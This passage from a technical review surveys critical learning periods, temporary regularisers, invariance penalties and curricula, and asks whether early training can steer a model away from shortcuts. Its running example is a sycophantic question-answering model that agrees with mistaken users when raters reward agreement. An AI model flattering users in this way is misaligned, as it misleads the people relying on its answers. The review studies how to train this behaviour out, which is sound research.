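Golatkar and colleagues described their result as a critical period, a stretch of training in which an intervention has effects that later training does not undo. The idea comes from biology, where a cataract in early childhood, unlike one in adulthood, can leave an eye with poor vision even after surgery. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) looked for the same effect in a network by damaging its early training data.

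They shrank each CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They trained networks on these blurred images for different numbers of epochs, then trained every network on the sharp images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. Forty epochs of blur raised the final error most during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or not at all later.

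The kind of damage also mattered. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail. Shortcuts resemble blurred images in that they contain enough information for the network to build on.

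To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information F, which describes how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the output distribution shifts by approximately

δᵀ F δ,

measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The total Fisher information rose sharply early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. With sharp images, the middle layers carried most of the information. With blurred images, the top layers did. If the blur ended early, the network could shift information back to the middle layers, but after a long blur these stayed underdeveloped.

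This account differs from the double well. The network's final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer, which Achille and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that the blur pushed the network into a bad attractor. If it had, accuracy should have dropped abruptly at some duration. They suggest that the network passes through narrow bottlenecks in the loss landscape early in training and cannot easily go back. They also found that stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp, so one regulariser may extend the time in which another can act.

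How much of the damage is permanent depends on the learning rate. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived almost closed the gap, and higher reset values gave better recovery. Without the reset, a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs starts on sharp images at less than 5% of the initial learning rate.

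Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, and took this as evidence that the falling rate was not the cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main runs. In Pawlak's experiments, restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs widened the gap. Finding a critical period at a constant but low rate therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the steps were too small for the network to recover.

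For a staged schedule, this means an effect can look permanent only because the learning rate was low after release. A later developer who fine-tunes the model at a higher rate might undo it. In Pawlak's last experiment, however, only some classes had damaged images at first. The trained network kept confusing those classes with others even though overall accuracy remained high, and resetting the learning rate was less effective against this damage. A narrow early bias may therefore be harder to notice and remove than a general one.

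Two other works suggest why early learning can persist without a built-in loss of flexibility. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. These periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and the analysis ties feature learning to competition between sources of information. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies neural speech models whose ability to learn stays fixed, and finds that they still reproduce the lasting effects of early language exposure seen in international adoptees. The proposed reason is that later learning builds on earlier structures, which then become hard to change. By this reasoning, an intended solution would last longer if the model had built other abilities on top of it before release.

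### A large initial learning rate as a staged regulariser

The falling learning rate in an ordinary training run can act as a staged regulariser. While the rate is high, noise keeps the network from learning certain patterns, which it learns only after developers reduce the rate (annealing). Li, Wei and Ma (2019) proved in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that this delay can change what a network has learned by the end of training.

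Their proof concerns a two-layer network and data with two kinds of pattern. One is noisy but simple, in that a straight boundary separates the classes, though the network needs many examples to find it. The other has little noise and is easy to memorise, but no straight boundary fits it. In their informal version, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the memorisable one, and 60% contain both.

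With a small learning rate from the start, training proceeds as follows:

1. The network quickly memorises the low-noise pattern, which appears in 80% of the examples.
2. It then classifies those examples correctly, so they produce almost no gradient.
3. Only the other 20% are left to teach it the noisy pattern, and these are too few.

With a large initial learning rate, noise keeps changing which hidden units are active. Memorising the low-noise pattern requires a precise arrangement of active units, so the network cannot do it yet and instead learns the noisy pattern from the full 80% of examples that contain it. After annealing, it also memorises the low-noise pattern.

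If p is the share of examples with only the noisy pattern, the small rate leads to a test error of at least about p. The large initial rate brings the error down to at most about

p √(d/N),

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. N is the number of examples and d the dimension of the noisy pattern, with N much larger than d.

The proof also shows that the network does not forget the noisy pattern after annealing, because small steps barely change which units are active. This is a rare theorem showing that a temporary constraint can have a lasting effect. But it relies on favourable data, since the examples with only the noisy pattern stay in the training set and continue to reward the network for having learned it. In the question-answering example, this corresponds to raters who reward the true answer.

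Li and colleagues tested a shortcut in CIFAR-10 by adding a 7 × 7 pixel patch that a network could memorise to predict the label. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% had both a picture and a patch. A network with a small learning rate picked up the patch almost immediately and reached 70% accuracy on clean images, while the same kind of network reached about 83% when trained on the full set without patches. With a large initial rate, the network did not use the patch until the rate was annealed at epoch 30.

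They also tested an explicit staged regulariser by keeping the learning rate small, adding random noise before each activation layer and reducing the noise at epoch 30. This delayed learning of the patch in the same way. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a similar noise schedule raised the validation accuracy of a network with a small learning rate by 4.72%.

So the network did learn the shortcut after release, but by then it had also learned from the pictures. Whether that counts as success depends on what the network does when the two cues disagree, for example when a picture of a cat carries the patch for a truck. Li and colleagues tested clean images and patches alone, but not images with conflicting patches. A sycophantic model could likewise know the right answer and still agree with a mistaken user.

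The proof also qualifies the argument from simplicity bias. At a small learning rate, the network first learned the pattern that requires the more complex classifier, because that pattern was less noisy. Developers therefore have to consider noise and learning rate as well as complexity to predict which solution a network will learn first.

### Temporary weight decay in language models

Recent experiments on language models avoid much of the difficulty with falling learning rates. Arefin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for the first 90% of training, so a window of weight decay shrank the weights by the same factor wherever it fell within that period. They also tested a Gram penalty, which discourages overlap between the columns of a weight matrix. The table shows how a window lasting 10% of training changed the final loss of a 162-million-parameter model, compared with training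 without either regulariser. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Start of window | Weight decay (nats) | Gram penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | −0.0177 | −0.0147 |
| 20% | −0.0241 | −0.0080 |
| 60% | +0.0063 | +0.0209 |

Weight decay from the start also helped at 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and a window from 60% also hurt. A late window leaves less time to recover, but it was still harmful when the 405-million-parameter models were compared after equal amounts of training since release. This supports Golatkar and colleagues' finding that early regularisation matters most, in a setting where a falling learning rate cannot be the main explanation.

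Removing the weight decay contributed to the benefit, which was generally not true for the image classifiers. At 405 million parameters, weight decay during only the first 20% of training lowered the final loss by 0.035 nats, while the same decay throughout training raised it by 0.088. Reducing the decay linearly to zero over the first 20% worked slightly better than applying constant decay over the first 10% and then stopping abruptly, with the same total amount of decay.

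The effect lasted after release because weight decay had left the model with smaller weights. An update of the same size changes smaller weights by a larger proportion, so the model continued to take relatively larger steps long after the decay had ended. To test this explanation, Arefin and colleagues took two models at the moment of release, one with early decay and one without, and rescaled the weight matrices of each to match the sizes in the other, leaving the directions of the weights unchanged. At 162 million parameters, rescaling gave the model without decay 96% of the benefit of early decay and removed 97% of that benefit from the model with decay. At 405 million, the figures were 91% and 71%.

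Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They define the effective learning rate of a weight matrix W as

η / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the matrix. They trained one model with weight decay and another without it, and adjusted only the learning rate of the second so that the effective rates matched. The two loss curves then differed by 0.0048 on average. Merely changing the random seed produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

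They explain delayed benefits by dividing the loss into a part that falls as the model learns and a part caused by noisy updates. A higher effective rate speeds up learning but also adds noise that hides the progress. When the rate falls late in training, the noise fades and the progress becomes visible. This would explain why the 1.4-billion-parameter model was worse at release but better at the end.

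These results make weight decay weaker evidence about steering. Its effect outlasts its removal, but what persists seems to be mainly a different step size, not a choice between two solutions. Step size can influence that choice indirectly, as the patch experiment showed, but nobody has tested this in these language models. Early decay also had mixed results with the widely used optimiser AdamW, improving Arefin and colleagues' 162-million-parameter model but making the 405-million-parameter one 0.011 nats worse.

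### Suppressing one structure in a language model

Testing steering requires penalising one particular way of solving the task, then removing the penalty. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this, using BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's attention heads, the components that determine which other words it draws on, tend to specialise in grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training it appeared abruptly, along with a steep fall in the loss, and the model's grammar improved soon afterwards.

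They added a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words:

L = L_MLM + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j).

L_MLM is BERT's usual loss. The first sum covers every word i in the text, and the second covers the words j that depend on it grammatically. The score γ is

γ(i, j) = max α(i, j) + max α(j, i),

where α(i, j) is the attention weight between the two words in one direction, and each maximum covers all heads and layers. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. In the staged runs, they set λ to 0.001 at first and to 0 at a chosen step.

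The results below are averages over three random seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE at 100,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
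| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| Suppressed, released at step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention damaged the model's grammar, so the model needed it, but suppressing it briefly gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. Under the penalty, the loss began to fall at about step 6,000 as the model adopted another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant context instead of grammatical neighbours. A short period without syntactic attention may have let the model start learning these other patterns earlier. However, the advantage is only 0.02, and step 3,000 was the best of several release times by the same measure, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

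The release time determined what happened to the suppressed structure:

- After an early release, such as at step 3,000, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training.
- Release during the shift to the other strategy, around step 6,000, produced the worst models on every measure.
- After a later release, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. These models were worse than the baseline, but better than those released during the shift.

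The pattern held when they compared all models 50,000 steps after release, so it was not just a result of some models having had less time without the penalty.

For a penalty on sycophancy, the early release would be a failure, because agreement with the user would return faster and stronger after being suppressed for a while. The late release is closer to what a staged schedule needs, because the model had settled on another strategy and kept it once the penalty was gone. This resembles the hysteresis in the double well, where the state remains in the well it has reached. The results also suggest that a penalty should not be released while the model is changing strategy, though one experiment on one structure is weak evidence for this. The structure that the late release kept out was also useful, so the experiment cannot show whether a harmful shortcut would stay away as reliably.

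*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applies the same penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which predict the next word instead of filling in gaps, and adds a penalty against attention heads that copy earlier text. The aim is to suppress an abrupt transition and test whether doing so changes later training, in which the models become worse at predicting human reading behaviour.

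Chen and colleagues also followed the model released from the penalty at step 3,000 for longer. By 300,000 steps its loss was 1.55, the same as without the penalty, and none of its advantages in quality was still statistically significant. They write that the critical period they observed "does not continue to hold at scale". Judged by loss alone, the temporary penalty only sped up training for a while.

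Three thousand steps of suppression, 1% of the training, left a measurable difference in behaviour after the difference in loss had gone. Chen and colleagues compared models' word predictions using total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any event. The distance between the released model and the baseline first shrank, then levelled off above the usual distance between two baseline models with different random seeds. The internal representations, however, became about as similar as those of two ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues did not determine which inputs caused the difference in predictions, so it is unknown whether the two models relied on different cues.

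## Penalties against shortcut features and the timing they need

The penalty that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT suppressed a structure the model needed, whereas a penalty meant to steer a model has to target a cue the model should not use. Researchers have built many penalties of this second kind for classifiers, and several fail unless they start at the right time. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used small networks. Two studies from 2025 tested other penalties and schedules.

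### Comparing several environments

A developer may suspect a shortcut without being able to name it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Grass is then a less stable clue than the cow's shape, whose link to cows is the same in both countries. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) keeps such datasets separate, as "environments", and looks for a rule that fits all of them equally well.

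More precisely, a network turns an input x into a representation Φ(x), and a classifier w turns that into a prediction. The representation is invariant if a single w is the best possible classifier in every environment. Testing this directly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived a penalty in four steps:

1. They replaced the strict requirement with a penalty on how far w is from the best classifier in each environment.
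2. They measured this by the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The distance between the two classifiers would be a poor measure, because it jumps abruptly at the point where the network stops using the shortcut.
3. They fixed w. Otherwise the network could shrink Φ and enlarge w to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They set w to the number 1, so that Φ(x) is itself the prediction.

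The quantity to minimise is then

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss there.

In the Coloured MNIST test, a model predicts whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

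A model that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% in the second. If it settles on 85% for both, the derivative is 0.087 in one and −0.087 in the other, and the squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A model that uses only shape can be 75% confident in both, with no penalty. However, the colour shortcut has the lower training loss, at 0.42 nats per example compared with 0.56 for shape, as sycophancy does when raters reward agreement. λ therefore has to be roughly 20 before shape has the lower total.

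| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

### Why the penalty starts low

The IRM results depend on a schedule in the published code. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives the original recipe as 500 epochs, the first 190 of which are a warm-up, with a penalty weight of 1,000,000. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) likewise imposes a large penalty, with λ between 10,000 and 100,000, only after step 190. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent rewrite of the code, describes the original schedule as starting at zero and then jumping to the high value, so the first phase is effectively ordinary training. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) instead raises λ linearly from zero and describes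 the schedule as crucial for IRM to converge.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong without this first phase. Suppose a model uses only shape and outputs h for one class and −h for the other, where h is the logarithm of the odds it gives to its answer. An untrained network has h close to zero. Rescaling a zero output changes nothing, so the penalty there is zero too. For small h, the total over the two environments is approximately

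constant − 0.5h + 0.125λh²,

which is lowest at h = 2/λ. With λ = 10,000, the model stops at h = 0.0002 and gives its answer a probability of 50.005%. The useful shape rule is at h = 1.10, but on the way there the penalty term rises to about 80, while the eventual gain in loss is only 0.26. A strong penalty therefore creates an extra minimum at a model that has learned nothing, and the barrier around it is far too high for gradient descent to cross.

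Ordinary training moves the network away from that minimum but towards colour, and the penalty then has to bring it back.

### Dependence on earlier training

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how much the length of the first phase matters. They tested nine methods against shortcuts on Coloured MNIST, each after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ordinary training. For every combination they tried five penalty weights and used the test data to pick the best result, which overstates the methods' performance. All nine methods failed when they started from random parameters. Ordinary training beforehand helped, but the best length followed no consistent pattern, and too much of it could reduce accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

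Plots of the penalties for a simplified problem with two binary cues showed that the path from the ordinary solution to the invariant one often led uphill or along a narrow ravine. A late penalty has the same difficulty in the double well, where the shortcut remains a minimum after the penalty returns.

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment tests more directly whether an effect lasts. They first trained a network on images without colour, so that it began with the intended solution, and then trained it on the coloured data with the largest penalty weight in their search. Under all six methods they report, test accuracy fell as training moved the network towards using colour, even though the penalty stayed in force throughout. They suggest that either the penalties were too weak or solutions that use colour can also satisfy them.

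Their remedy is to prepare the features before applying a penalty. They train a network, separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, and train a second network to do well on both groups, so it has to find other features. A final network learns to reproduce the predictions of both. They can then freeze its features and apply a penalty only while training the last layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent for IRM and two related penalties. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, and IGA penalises differences in gradients.

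| Penalty | Random start | After ordinary training | On frozen, varied features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 70.0 |
| None | 27.3 | 27.3 | 35.6 |

A network that never saw colour reached 72.1%. Training with frozen features came close to this, and the length of ordinary training no longer mattered. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the penalty did not improve results when the features were frozen. With frozen features, ordinary training reached 78.2% and IRM reached 78.0%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training from the usual start.

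Other researchers have found the first phase less delicate. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that ordinary pretraining can probably replace the more delicate schedules for raising the penalty, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* finds that 50 epochs of warm-up, instead of the usual 190, are enough with small batches. These remarks come from experimental appendices, and the 2022 paper used test performance to choose its ranges of settings. They support having a first phase but don't give a rule for its length.

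### Objections to invariance penalties

The main objection in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) is that a model can have zero penalty without being invariant. The penalty depends on only one number per environment. A model that uses two binary cues, such as shape and colour, and treats the two classes symmetrically has two free outputs, one for when the cues agree and one for when they conflict. With a squared loss, the outputs that have zero penalty in one environment form an ellipse through the origin, and the ellipses for two environments can cross at up to four points. One of these points is the model that has learned nothing, and another is the intended solution. Any others are models that use colour but still have zero penalty.

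*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) shows that IRM has a different problem in large networks, where it reduces to ordinary training if the model overfits. A model that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss left in any environment, so rescaling its outputs cannot help and the penalty vanishes, whichever cue the model uses. IRM methods performed much worse with even a slightly larger model or slightly less data. To fix this, Lin estimates the penalty over a probability distribution of classifiers instead of a single one.

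IRM has also failed on a variant of its own coloured-digit test. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to digits coloured in a different way and found no improvement over ordinary training, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

Some replies change the penalty and others change its schedule. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the failures to IRM imposing invariance indirectly, and proposes a different condition that provably works for linear problems with enough environments. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) adjusts the penalty weights automatically during training, and finds better solutions than an exhaustive search over fixed weights. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* partly defends IRM. IRM and ordinary training do about equally well if only the mix of inputs changes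 between environments. But when the misleading cue is an effect of the label, as colour is here, ordinary training remains biased however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the intended solution.

### When L2 regularisation favours the shortcut

Without separate environments, a developer might fall back on a generic regulariser such as L2 regularisation, the squared-weight penalty behind weight decay. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which stronger L2 regularisation increases reliance on the shortcut.

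In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and a linear model receives three kinds of input:

- a stable feature, which always equals y;
- a shortcut, 10z, where z equals y in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples;
- several hundred inputs of pure noise.

The stable feature alone would give perfect accuracy. Yet with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, ordinary training classified every training example correctly and scored below 40% on the test. The model used the shortcut for the roughly 900 examples where it works and memorised the others from their noise. With 800 inputs, an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties reduced it to below its level with no penalty.

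Puli and colleagues explain this by a limit on the size of the weights. The shortcut input is ten times as large as the stable feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. Used alone, the shortcut reaches its lowest loss, 0.325 nats, at a weight of 0.22. The stable feature needs a weight of 0.96 to reach the same loss. Because the penalty depends on squared weights, it is 19 times as large for the stable feature.

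We can calculate the effect by leaving out the noise and minimising the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When λ is below about 0.07, the stable feature outweighs the shortcut, so the model is right even where z is misleading. Above that, the model follows z. At λ = 1, the shortcut contributes 1.86 to the output and the stable feature only 0.19, so test accuracy would be 10%.

This simplified problem has only one minimum for each λ. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the model smoothly back to the stable feature, and an early period of heavy regularisation does no lasting harm. In a deep network, which can have several minima, the model might keep using the shortcut.

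Removing the penalty is not enough once the noise returns. When a straight boundary can separate the data, ordinary training tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin (the output multiplied by the correct label) of at least 1. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough and fails on few enough examples, and there are enough noise inputs to memorise those examples. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

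But weight decay does not always favour the shortcut. On CelebA, a set of photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, combining a high learning rate with strong weight decay raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the model classifies worst) by 20 points over a weaker combination. Puli and colleagues suggest that the stronger combination made training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. They propose penalising large outputs directly by adding λf(x)² to the loss, where f(x) is the model's output. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for predicting the type of bird, this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5%, averaged over two runs.

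That approach assumes that some feature completely determines the label. No feature does in Coloured MNIST, because some labels are flipped at random, and Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty drove a network away from the intended solution there.

### What the developer has to know

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, divide a model's inputs into three groups. Known concepts are features the developer knows cause the answer. Unknown concepts are also causes, but the developer cannot tell them apart from the third group, the shortcuts. They analyse five regularisers, including L1, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and L2. They apply L1 and L2 only to the unknown concepts and shortcuts.

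In one of their synthetic tests, the answer is

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are known concepts and U₁ and U₂ unknown ones. They then add a shortcut S that is related to the answer in training but random in the test. The results depended on what S contained:

- If S was a mixture of C₁ and C₂, all the methods removed it. The known concepts supply the same information without a penalty, so any weight on S is a pure cost.
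- If S was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, most methods failed. Y is then simply 4C₁ + S, so one shortcut can replace both unknown concepts.
- If S was the answer plus noise, most methods failed again.

The second case can be worked out by hand. Once S is scaled to the same spread as the other inputs, the L1 penalty is 2.29 for using S and 3 for using U₁ and U₂, so L1 puts all the weight on the shortcut. L2 splits the prediction between S and the other two inputs, with about 49% coming from S.

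The exception was causal effect regularisation, which penalises each input in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the answer. In these tests, Hong and colleagues set the effect of the shortcut, S, to 0.001 and that of every other input to 1, which makes the penalty on S a thousand times as strong. In the same calculation, the share left to S falls to about 0.1%. The method succeeded because the researchers had specified which input was the shortcut.

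On real data, suitable penalties worked on a version of Coloured MNIST. But in MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as a shortcut, and penalties strong enough to suppress that shortcut also reduced accuracy. In a small neural network, the regularisers failed even when the shortcut contained only known concepts, which had been the easy case for a linear model.

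An unpenalised feature helps when it is a real cause of the answer, but it can also substitute for the shortcut. In the question-answering example, suppose the developer penalises reliance on the user's stated view, but the wording of the question also reveals that view 90% of the time. The user is right 95% of the time, so the wording indicates the true answer in about 86% of cases. A model that relied on the wording would have a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It would score well on a test that removes only the stated view but would still be sycophantic.

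Separate environments do not solve this problem if the labels are wrong. Suppose one group of users is right 95% of the time and another 80%. If raters reward the truth, agreement with the user predicts the reward 95% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, and IRM can use this difference to detect agreement as a shortcut. But if raters always reward agreement, it predicts the reward perfectly in both groups, while the evidence predicts it 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other, so IRM would penalise the intended solution.

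### Schedules for concept penalties in medical imaging

A developer can also reward the use of a feature that should matter, instead of penalising the shortcut. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, do this for features such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, a sign of diabetic eye disease. They paste patches showing the feature into healthy images and patches of healthy tissue into others, then find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. In the version they used to compare schedules, the penalty is smallest when the network's activity lies along such directions.

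They compared three schedules on an artificial task, which was to detect squares. In training, every square came with diagonal stripes, which were absent from the test. The total loss was

β(t) × classification loss + α(t) × concept penalty.

| Schedule | Weights during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static | β = 1 and α constant, with an optional delay before α starts | best overall, with no delay |
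| Dynamic | α rises while β falls | no significant difference from static (p = 0.76) |
| Three-stage | classification only, then concept penalty only, then classification with the lower layers frozen | significantly worse (p < 0.0001) |

The preference for an immediate start seems to contradict the experience with IRM, but two differences could explain the discrepancy. The network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it did not start from random parameters. The penalty also depends on the direction of the network's activity and not its size, so shrinking the outputs towards zero does not reduce it. Neither study varied these two factors separately, so this explanation is an inference.

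Of the three schedules, only the three-stage one has a release. Corbetta and colleagues designed it to keep the classification task from mixing shortcuts into the concept features. However, the first stage gives the network time to learn the stripes without any penalty, and the second stops rewarding correct answers altogether. Either could explain the poor result. Because the lower layers stay frozen after release, the experiment does not show whether they would have kept the concept under further training.

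On real eye images with artificial markers as the shortcut, the choice of settings mattered as much as the penalty. Corbetta and colleagues first tuned the settings on validation images in which the markers still matched the diagnosis. This brought little improvement because the search favoured settings that let the network exploit the markers. They then reused the settings from the squares task, with a strong penalty from the first step, and accuracy on images with reversed markers improved substantially. A developer tuning a schedule therefore needs at least some examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For sycophancy, these would be questions on which the user is mistaken and the developer knows the truth.

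## Ordering the training data

A developer who cannot write a penalty for a shortcut can still choose which examples the network sees first. A planned order, usually from easy to hard, is called a curriculum. A curriculum could bring the network to the same solution sooner, which saves money, or to a different solution, which is what steering requires. Most experiments on curricula measure accuracy, which can rise in either case.

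### A curriculum as a continuation method

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z in the full training set. A curriculum gives each example a weight W_s(z) between 0 and 1 and draws the training data from

Q_s(z) ∝ W_s(z) P(z),

where s rises from 0 to 1. No weight may fall along the way, and the entropy of Q_s, a measure of how varied the data are, has to rise. At s = 1 every weight is 1 and the network trains on the full data. The average loss under Q_s therefore changes step by step into the real objective, which makes the curriculum a continuation method. As with a falling penalty, a solution survives only if its minimum does.

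The definition leaves open which examples come first, and for steering this choice matters a great deal. Take the question-answering example with raters who reward the truth. Suppose training starts with a weight of 1 on each of the 50 questions where the user is wrong and 1/19 on each of the other 950. The two groups then count equally, and the loss is

½ L_right + ½ L_wrong = L + 0.45 (L_wrong − L_right),

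where L_right and L_wrong are the average losses on the two groups and L is the ordinary loss. The reweighting thus amounts to a regulariser with a penalty weight of 0.45, which falls to zero as the 950 weights rise to 1. At the start, a model that relies only on the user's view can do no better than guessing.

Putting easy examples first can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer measures difficulty by the loss of a model that always assigns 95% probability to the user's view. Each question where the user is right then scores 0.05, and each of the 50 where the user is wrong scores 3.0. The first stage contains only questions where the user is right, so the penalty weight in the formula becomes −0.05 and the shortcut of agreeing with the user fits the data perfectly. But if raters reward agreement, the labels on the 50 questions are wrong, and starting with those questions would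 teach sycophancy directly.

Bengio and colleagues proposed that a curriculum affects both how fast a model learns and which solution it reaches. In one experiment on speed, they trained a one-layer classifier on 200 examples, some with many distracting inputs. Over 500 repetitions, the classifier made fewer errors at the end of training when the examples with the fewest distracting inputs came first.

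Bengio and colleagues found evidence for a different solution in a network with three hidden layers, which they trained to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full variety of shapes. Across 20 random seeds, switching at epoch 128 of 256 gave the lowest test error. Networks trained on both sets together from the start did significantly worse, so the extra examples did not explain the gain. Both kinds of network had stopped improving on the full task, so the researchers inferred that the two procedures had reached different local minima. They tracked the effect for at most 128 epochs after the switch, in a network that is tiny by present standards.

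### Speed and final accuracy in image classifiers

Later work on larger image classifiers gave less support to the idea that ordering the training data leads a network to a different solution. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, showed that an ideal curriculum changes the optimisation landscape but, under mild conditions, does not move its global minimum, so a network could reach the same minimum more easily.

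The largest test, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), trained more than 25,000 models. Wu and colleagues scored each image by how reliably networks classify it when it is left out of their training data. Training then began with part of the data and added the rest according to one of 180 schedules. The schedules differed in the share of images available at the start, when the full set became available, and how the share grew in between. For each schedule, they added the images in three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. The random order was a control that kept the growing data set but removed the effect of difficulty.

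Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 35,200 steps, or about 100 epochs. Many schedules beat the average of 540 ordinary runs. However, the best of 180 schedules will usually look good by luck, so they also divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and compared the schedules with the best group. No schedule in any order was significantly better than that group. The hardest-first order changed which images the networks learned early, but it made no difference to final accuracy.

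Order mattered when training was short. There was still no gain at 17,600 steps, but easiest-first training beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps, and by a larger margin at 352, which is about one epoch. Random order also beat ordinary training at 352 steps, so part of the gain came from starting with a small data set. Similarly, on FOOD101, a set of 75,000 training photographs of food, a curriculum helped over 5 epochs but not over 100. These gains come from faster learning and disappear if training continues.

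A curriculum also helped when Wu and colleagues assigned random labels to between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 images, even in full-length runs. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. The network reached a better solution because those images were left out permanently, so the result doesn't suggest that training on them later would have been harmless.

Even a permanent filter may not be enough to prevent a model from learning a shortcut. If raters reward agreement, a developer could remove the 50 questions with wrong labels, but the shortcut and the intended solution would both fit the remaining 950. Neither Golatkar and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues could have detected a shortcut in their experiments, because it would also have worked on their test images.

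### What remains of the first stage

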